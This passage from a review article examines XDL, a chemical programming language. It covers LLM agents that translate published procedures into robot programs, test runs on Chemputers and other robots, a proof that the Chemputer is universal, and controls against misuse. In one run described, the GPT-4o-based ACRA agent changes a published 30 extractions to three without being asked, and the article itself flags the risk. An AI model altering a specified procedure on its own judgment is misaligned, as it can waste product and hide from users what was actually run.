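The 94.67% is the pass rate on the critique agent's check, not a measure of accuracy. The critique agent and the XDL agent both use GPT-4o, so if one misinterprets a phrase, the other may well do the same. Pagel and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't guarantee a complete or accurate program. They compared programs by hand for only eight procedures. ACRA did better than SynthReader on these, and the results supported keeping the critique agent.

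### Learning from earlier translations

ACRA stores each program that passes the checks. When it translates a new procedure, the prompt includes the five most similar earlier procedures with their XDL. This collection started with 62 programs that the group had already published. A second store holds explanations of things that chemists usually leave unsaid. The group started it by annotating five procedures in detail. ACRA can also put questions to a chemist and save the answers for later.

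Pagel and colleagues measured the effect of these sources by translating 75 procedures several times with different parts of the system removed. With the full system, 93.3% passed all the checks. This fell to 89.3% without the collection of earlier programs, and to 85.3% without any of the stores or chemical databases. The larger drop is only six procedures, so chance could account for some of it. Almost all the programs were still valid XDL without the extra information, so it mainly helped them pass the later checks.

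The chemical data matters even for programs that pass the checks. In this experiment, one program that ACRA wrote without the databases set too high a temperature for refluxing a methanol solution, yet still passed. The simulation tested whether the heater could reach that temperature, but not whether it was right for methanol.

The choice of model also mattered. Pagel and colleagues tried two openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters as the XDL agent, and neither produced any valid XDL. More recent models would probably handle the syntax much better. *Context is all you need* (2026) reports that Claude models from version 4.5 and GPT models from version 5.2 mostly write valid code at the first attempt in Chemasim, an obscure language for simulating chemical plants, when the prompt includes documentation and examples. CLAIRify's loop was built to solve a similar problem, so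 it may now be largely unnecessary for syntax, though valid Chemasim code could still describe the wrong process.

Other researchers still train models specifically for chemical procedures. In *ChemActor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on examples that a language model had generated. Their model improved on an earlier one by 10%, but it writes general lists of actions rather than XDL.

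### Steps that XDL doesn't have

A faithful translation is impossible if XDL has no step for what the chemist did. The critique agent flags such cases, and Pagel and colleagues grouped 350 of them into 26 proposed features. Some would only add a property to an existing step, such as the rate at which a vessel heats or cools. Others would need new hardware, such as a module for thin-layer chromatography, a quick test chemists use to follow a reaction. The team also analysed keywords from about 65 million procedures in the Reaxys database, but this analysis gave much vaguer suggestions.

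The Toronto group added a line to the prompt to handle cloudiness, but adding a feature takes the Glasgow developers more work. They have to define the step in XDL, write the software that carries it out on each type of robot and, for new equipment, write the code that communicates with the device.

### The six robot runs

Pagel and colleagues ran six of ACRA's programs, four on a Chemputer and two on the Opentrons OT-2, a commercial liquid-handling robot. The OT-2 supported only some XDL steps, so the team documented only those in the prompt. Both OT-2 reactions gave yields that the team described as good. However, all the yields in the study are for crude products, whose purity the team checked by nuclear magnetic resonance.

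Two of the Chemputer programs came from English procedures, and ACRA had to estimate values for both. It turned a dropwise addition into a 10-minute transfer, and it estimated how much liquid to add to adjust the acidity because the robot couldn't control pH. ACRA flagged the pH adjustment as a step it couldn't reproduce exactly.

The third program came from a German teaching manual, where one step is to lift the flask halfway out of an oil bath. A Chemputer can't do that, so ACRA lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C. This has the same purpose, but 50 °C is a guess, since the temperature in a half-raised flask would depend on the glassware and the bath.

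The fourth synthesis, of a protected sugar, came from a research paper that called for 30 extractions with 20 mL of ethyl acetate each. ACRA changed this to three extractions without being told to. Thirty is unusually high and may well be a misprint, as Pagel and colleagues believe. But if the number was correct, the change could have left much of the product behind. Unrequested changes are also risky in a system meant to verify published procedures, because a run might fail because of the change and not the original procedure.

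The edit can't explain this result, because the robot detected no conversion of the starting materials and extraction only happens after the reaction. A chemist then followed the published procedure closely with different equipment and couldn't reproduce the synthesis either. Pagel and colleagues concluded that the procedure wouldn't work without substantial changes or more detail than the paper provided.

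## What running the programs has shown, and who can use them

The failed sugar synthesis in Pagel and colleagues' study is evidence against the published procedure only if the robot reliably carries out procedures that work. The evidence would be stronger if a different machine running the same file failed in the same way. The Glasgow group claims both reliability and portability for XDL, but the evidence for reliability is better.

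### One file on several robots

Mehr and colleagues claimed in 2020 that one XDL file could run on several platforms "without alteration", as long as each could perform the basic operations the file required. To demonstrate this, they made a polyoxometalate, a large cluster of metal and oxygen atoms, on a high-throughput robot whose commands were completely different from the Chemputer's. The patent application, *AUTOMATED CHEMICAL SYNTHESIS PLATFORM*, includes hardware layouts for making the same cluster on both machines.

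This was only one compound, and its synthesis demanded little of the software. The second robot could not heat or filter, so the procedure can have involved little more than adding and stirring liquids. The commands clearly worked on both machines, but the article gives no yield from either, so a reader can't tell how closely the results agreed.

The 2022 database was a much larger test. Rohrbach and colleagues translated 103 procedures into XDL and ran 53 of them successfully on seven Chemputers. The group hadn't yet tried some of the other 50, so 53 out of 103 isn't a success rate. They started with the most cited procedures in *Organic Syntheses* and then picked others by hand to cover the main classes of organic reaction. An average procedure had 20 XDL instructions, which the software expanded into 266 operations. The final versions took a total of more than 1,000 hours to run.

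Rohrbach and colleagues describe the yields as generally comparable to the published ones "after a period of process development". They ran a procedure, analysed the product, changed the XDL and ran it again until the yield and purity were good enough. These yields therefore come from finished XDL files, and a first translation could do much worse. The database also keeps the less successful versions, so a later user can see which changes mattered.

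To find out how repeatable a finished file is, the team ran one reaction 12 times, choosing one that depends on accurate temperature control and a steady rate of addition. Ten runs succeeded, with an average yield of 94% and a minimum of 89%. In the other two, the robot misjudged the boundary between two liquid layers. The team counted both runs as failures, although a chemist could have restarted the machine and recovered the product.

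Those are good results for an automated synthesis. Rohrbach and colleagues go further and say that anyone who runs a finished file on compatible hardware can expect identical results without more development. The repeat runs all used the group's own kind of machine, so they couldn't test this claim.

In *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability* (2024), Rauschen, Guy, Hein and Cronin used XDL with two Chemputers, an Opentrons liquid handler and a Kinova robot arm. Zhang, Guy and colleagues, in *Leveraging GPT-4 to transform chemistry from paper to practice* (2024), describe the outcome as a successful transfer of procedures between different platforms in different countries. A robot arm has little in common with a Chemputer's pumps and valves, so this is a better test of portability than using seven Chemputers in one group. It isn't an independent replication,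 though, since Cronin was an author of the first paper, and Guy and Hein worked on both.

### When the starting materials change

Besides running a program on a new machine, chemists also want to reuse it for related compounds. In that case, the chemistry can cause problems even when the robot works correctly.

Rauschen, Ayme and colleagues used XDL and a Chemputer to make four rotaxanes (*A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines*, 2025). A rotaxane is a ring threaded onto an axle, with a bulky group at each end of the axle to stop the ring slipping off. The four compounds shared a four-step route and differed in their end groups. The syntheses took about 60 hours each and averaged 800 basic operations. The yields of the final step were 8%, 15%, 16% and 63%.

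One of the starting materials reacted far more slowly than its alternative, and the team had to change the reaction time in the XDL by hand. The robot adjusted the amount of acid in the final step without help. This step needs enough acid for the ring to bind to the axle, but not so much that the end of the axle stops reacting. The right amount depends on how much axle the previous steps have produced, so the robot measured this by nuclear magnetic resonance and calculated the acid from the result. Rauschen and colleagues believe that no automated multistep synthesis had done this before.

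They also rearranged the Chemputer's valves so that it needed four pumps instead of twelve. The new layout required changes to the software that finds a path through the tubing, because the old version could have left some branches uncleaned. A chemist who receives the XDL file doesn't have to know any of this, but XDL's independence from hardware relies on somebody doing this kind of work for each new machine design.

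### The argument that a Chemputer can make anything

In 2026, the Glasgow group published two papers making the more ambitious claim that the Chemputer is universal. To prove that XDL is Turing complete, they had to show that XDL and a Turing machine can each simulate the other. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules. The coloured-liquid computer that Gahler and colleagues built is half of the argument.

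The group's software could already simulate an XDL run on an ordinary computer, and a Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer, so a Turing machine can simulate an XDL run. The rows of vials showed that XDL can also simulate a Turing machine, with its conditions and loops acting as the table of rules. The Chemputer added two numbers and ran a "busy beaver", a standard exercise in which a tiny program writes as many ones as it can before it stops. The program had three internal states and wrote six ones.

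Neither direction involves any chemistry. The software simulates a run by working through the robot's commands, without determining whether a reaction will give the intended product. The demonstration with the vials didn't need any reactions.

A drawback of Turing completeness is that, once XDL has unrestricted loops, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary XDL program will ever finish. Gahler and colleagues point out that this matters less in chemistry, where reactions stop and reagents run out. The software can also impose a time limit.

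*Chemputer and chemputation* attempts to extend the argument to the chemistry itself. In this paper, Cronin, Pagel and Sharma describe a theoretical machine whose tape is a series of vessels. The machine has four primitive operations: it can add matter, subtract matter, add energy or subtract energy. The authors build familiar laboratory operations from these:

| Operation | Primitives, in order | In the laboratory |
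|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Add matter, add energy, subtract matter | Add a solvent, mix, separate |
| Crystallisation | Add energy, subtract energy, subtract matter | Heat, cool, filter |
| Distillation | Add energy, subtract matter, subtract energy, add matter | Heat, remove vapour, cool, collect |

This scheme seems broad enough to fit any laboratory operation, but it would also fit baking bread. The primitive "subtract matter" covers both draining off a solvent and isolating a pure product. It doesn't specify which matter to remove, though much of a chemist's skill lies in removing the right matter.

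Across the 117 routes analysed, the number of XDL steps grew roughly in line with the number of reactions, with 13 steps for one single-reaction synthesis and 18 for another. This suggests that programs for longer syntheses won't become unmanageable, but the paper's chart covers only routes with one to three reactions. Temperatures ranged from −45 °C to 140 °C, whereas Mehr and colleagues' survey of published procedures had included a module for reaching −85 °C.

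### How many copies a synthesis needs

Cronin, Pagel and Sharma also require a synthesis to produce enough perfect copies of a molecule for an instrument to detect. Suppose that detection takes φ perfect copies, that building the molecule takes *a* steps, and that each step has a probability ε of introducing an error. The total number of copies the machine has to make is then

$$N \ge \frac{\varphi}{(1-\varepsilon)^{a}}$$

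If each of 20 steps has a 5% error rate, about 36% of copies (0.95²⁰) will be flawless. The machine would have to make about 2.8 copies for every perfect one.

That is an easy target, because the authors put φ at between a million and 100 million molecules, and a milligram of a typical drug contains roughly 10¹⁸. If the error rate stayed at 5%, a machine that started building one mole of copies (about 6 × 10²³) would still have a million perfect ones after nearly 800 steps. The authors' simulation reaches the limit sooner because they assume that errors become more likely as the molecule grows.

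The formula is also difficult to apply to a real synthesis, because *a* is the assembly index, not the number of laboratory steps. The index is the smallest number of joins needed to build the molecule's structure from its bonds if each piece can be reused once it exists. A chemist who buys a complicated starting material skips many of these joins, while one who adds a protecting group and later removes it carries out two reactions that contribute nothing to the index. The authors stress this difference. A robot's errors occur in laboratory steps, so a chemist can't simply take ε from measured yields.

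### The missing reaction in the proof

The authors argue for universality by induction, a method of proof that starts with a simple case and shows that each case leads to the next. They begin with simple compounds, then assume that the Chemputer can make every compound that takes *k* steps. For a compound that takes one more step, they state that a suitable *k*-step precursor exists, along with a reaction that converts it into the target. If so, the machine can make compounds of any complexity.

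The precursor and the reaction are what chemists have to find when they plan a new synthesis. If *k* counts the steps of a route that somebody has already worked out, both exist by definition, and the argument shows only that a machine that can perform every step of a known route can perform the whole route. If no route is known, the argument is circular because it assumes that both exist.

The definition of a target compound has a similar problem, because it requires, among other conditions, that the molecule "should be accessible by chemputation". The proof that each target has a finite synthesis relies partly on this definition, so it establishes universality only in a very weak sense, that the machine can make every molecule accessible to it.

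Their section on practical limitations is more cautious. They acknowledge that chemists' incomplete knowledge of reactions, especially in complex organic and biological chemistry, restricts what a Chemputer can reliably make. They describe hardware that can switch between any set of processes as a significant engineering challenge. The proof relies on the machine detecting and correcting errors at every step. Leonov and colleagues' sensors do some of this, but the paper describes most of the system in the future tense, including the algorithms that would redesign a failing route during a run.

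A chemist deciding whether to use a Chemputer can learn more from the 53 successful procedures in the 2022 database than from the proof, because the procedures involved specific reactions on specific hardware, and each product was analysed.

### Whether XDL is a shared standard

Mehr and colleagues published the source code for XDL and SynthReader, along with the formal schema that defines a valid file, and put ChemIDE online. SelectScience's *‘Digital chemistry’ breakthrough turns words into molecules*, a trade-press version of the 2020 announcement, called XDL "a new open-source language".

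They also declared a UK patent filing, and Rohrbach and colleagues declared another in 2022. The main claim in the US application covers the whole process, from tagging a written procedure to checking that the robot has the necessary hardware. XDL appears in a later claim as one example of an instruction format. On a plain reading, a chemist who writes an XDL file by hand isn't carrying out the process in the main claim. A company building its own text-to-robot converter would have more reason to ask a lawyer, particularly since claims can change before a patent office grants them.

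Access to the newest software is more restricted. Gahler and colleagues posted their XDL procedures and a reference version of the software in a public archive. They offer the version still in development to "collaborators upon request" and warn that it may change. That is normal for a research group, but an equipment maker would want a stable specification and some say in how it develops. They end the paper by looking forward to "establishing an open standard for the community", so even the developers regard the standard as unfinished.

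XDL has users outside Glasgow. Cronin, Pagel and Sharma count at least 12 platforms that have run it, in their own group and in collaborating teams. The University of Toronto's CLAIRify later became part of ORGANA, an AI assistant for an automated electrochemistry laboratory. Zhang and colleagues mention an international search for organic laser materials that used XDL. This is a respectable record for a research language, though much of it involves Cronin's group.

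### Formats that compete with XDL

Zhang and colleagues did not use XDL, even though some of them had worked on the 2024 XDL study. They wanted a system that a chemist with no programming experience could use with an off-the-shelf machine, the Mettler Toledo EasyMax reactor. Using XDL would have required extra software to translate its steps for that machine. The EasyMax can already import experiments in its own XML format, so the team had GPT-4 write files in that format.

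The team used one prompt to turn a published procedure into numbered steps with exact quantities, and a second to turn those steps into an EasyMax file. They ran three published reactions this way without editing the imported files, and confirmed that each gave the expected product. A person still had to add the reagents when the software signaled for them.

GPT-4 also handled some details that earlier converters couldn't. In one procedure, it converted quantities given in moles and ratios into masses. In another, where the timing of an addition was given as the number of measurements taken so far, it calculated the time in minutes.

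GPT-4 was less reliable on a longer procedure. In all ten attempts, it used the correct equation to calculate the mass of one reagent but got the molecular weight wrong, so the mass was wrong too. The team recommended keeping procedures to about 120 words or 15 steps because of the limits on the model's output in 2024. Current models can write far more, but CLAIRify's verifier would miss this kind of error, because a file with a wrong mass can still be valid.

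Other laboratories have their own formats. IBM's RXN for Chemistry translates prose into commands for IBM's remotely operated laboratory, using action names and properties that differ from XDL's. Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial laboratory that customers control over the internet, uses its own Symbolic Lab Language.

These alternatives weaken one of the arguments for XDL in 2020, that a common language spared chemists from learning new commands for every machine. That benefit is smaller if a language model can write for each machine directly, as Zhang and colleagues also showed by having GPT-4 produce Python code for a different setup. A common language still helps with storing procedures and comparing results between laboratories. An EasyMax file records what one reactor should do, so somebody would have to translate it again before another machine could repeat the experiment.

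### Misuse and control of access

In the University of Glasgow's *'Digital chemistry' breakthrough turns words into molecules* (2020), Cronin said that users could share XDL files and that this might one day help doctors make drugs on demand. A tested file reduces the skill a person needs, so it could also help someone with harmful intentions. XDL's usual checks test whether a program is valid and matches the source text, and whether the robot has the right equipment. The safety information in the patent application covers matters such as whether a vessel can withstand the reagents. A harmful synthesis could pass all of these checks. Zhang and colleagues note that when chemists use ChatGPT to write the program, preventing hazardous scripts depends largely on the model provider's safeguards.

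Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a general policy review of automated research, recommend that people who understand an experiment approve both the plan and the executable code, and remain accountable for the run. To make this easier, they want developers to provide plain-language summaries, much like the English sentences ChemIDE already shows. They also recommend blocking changes after approval, monitoring for unauthorised access and letting a supervisor stop a run. They think commercial cloud laboratories are likely to offer more protection than unattended machines. XDL's compiled files could help with part of this. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the hardware graph and runs only on a controller linked to that graph, so a laboratory could approve a particular file for a particular machine. The original XDL file has no such restriction, so anyone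 with another suitable robot could compile it again.
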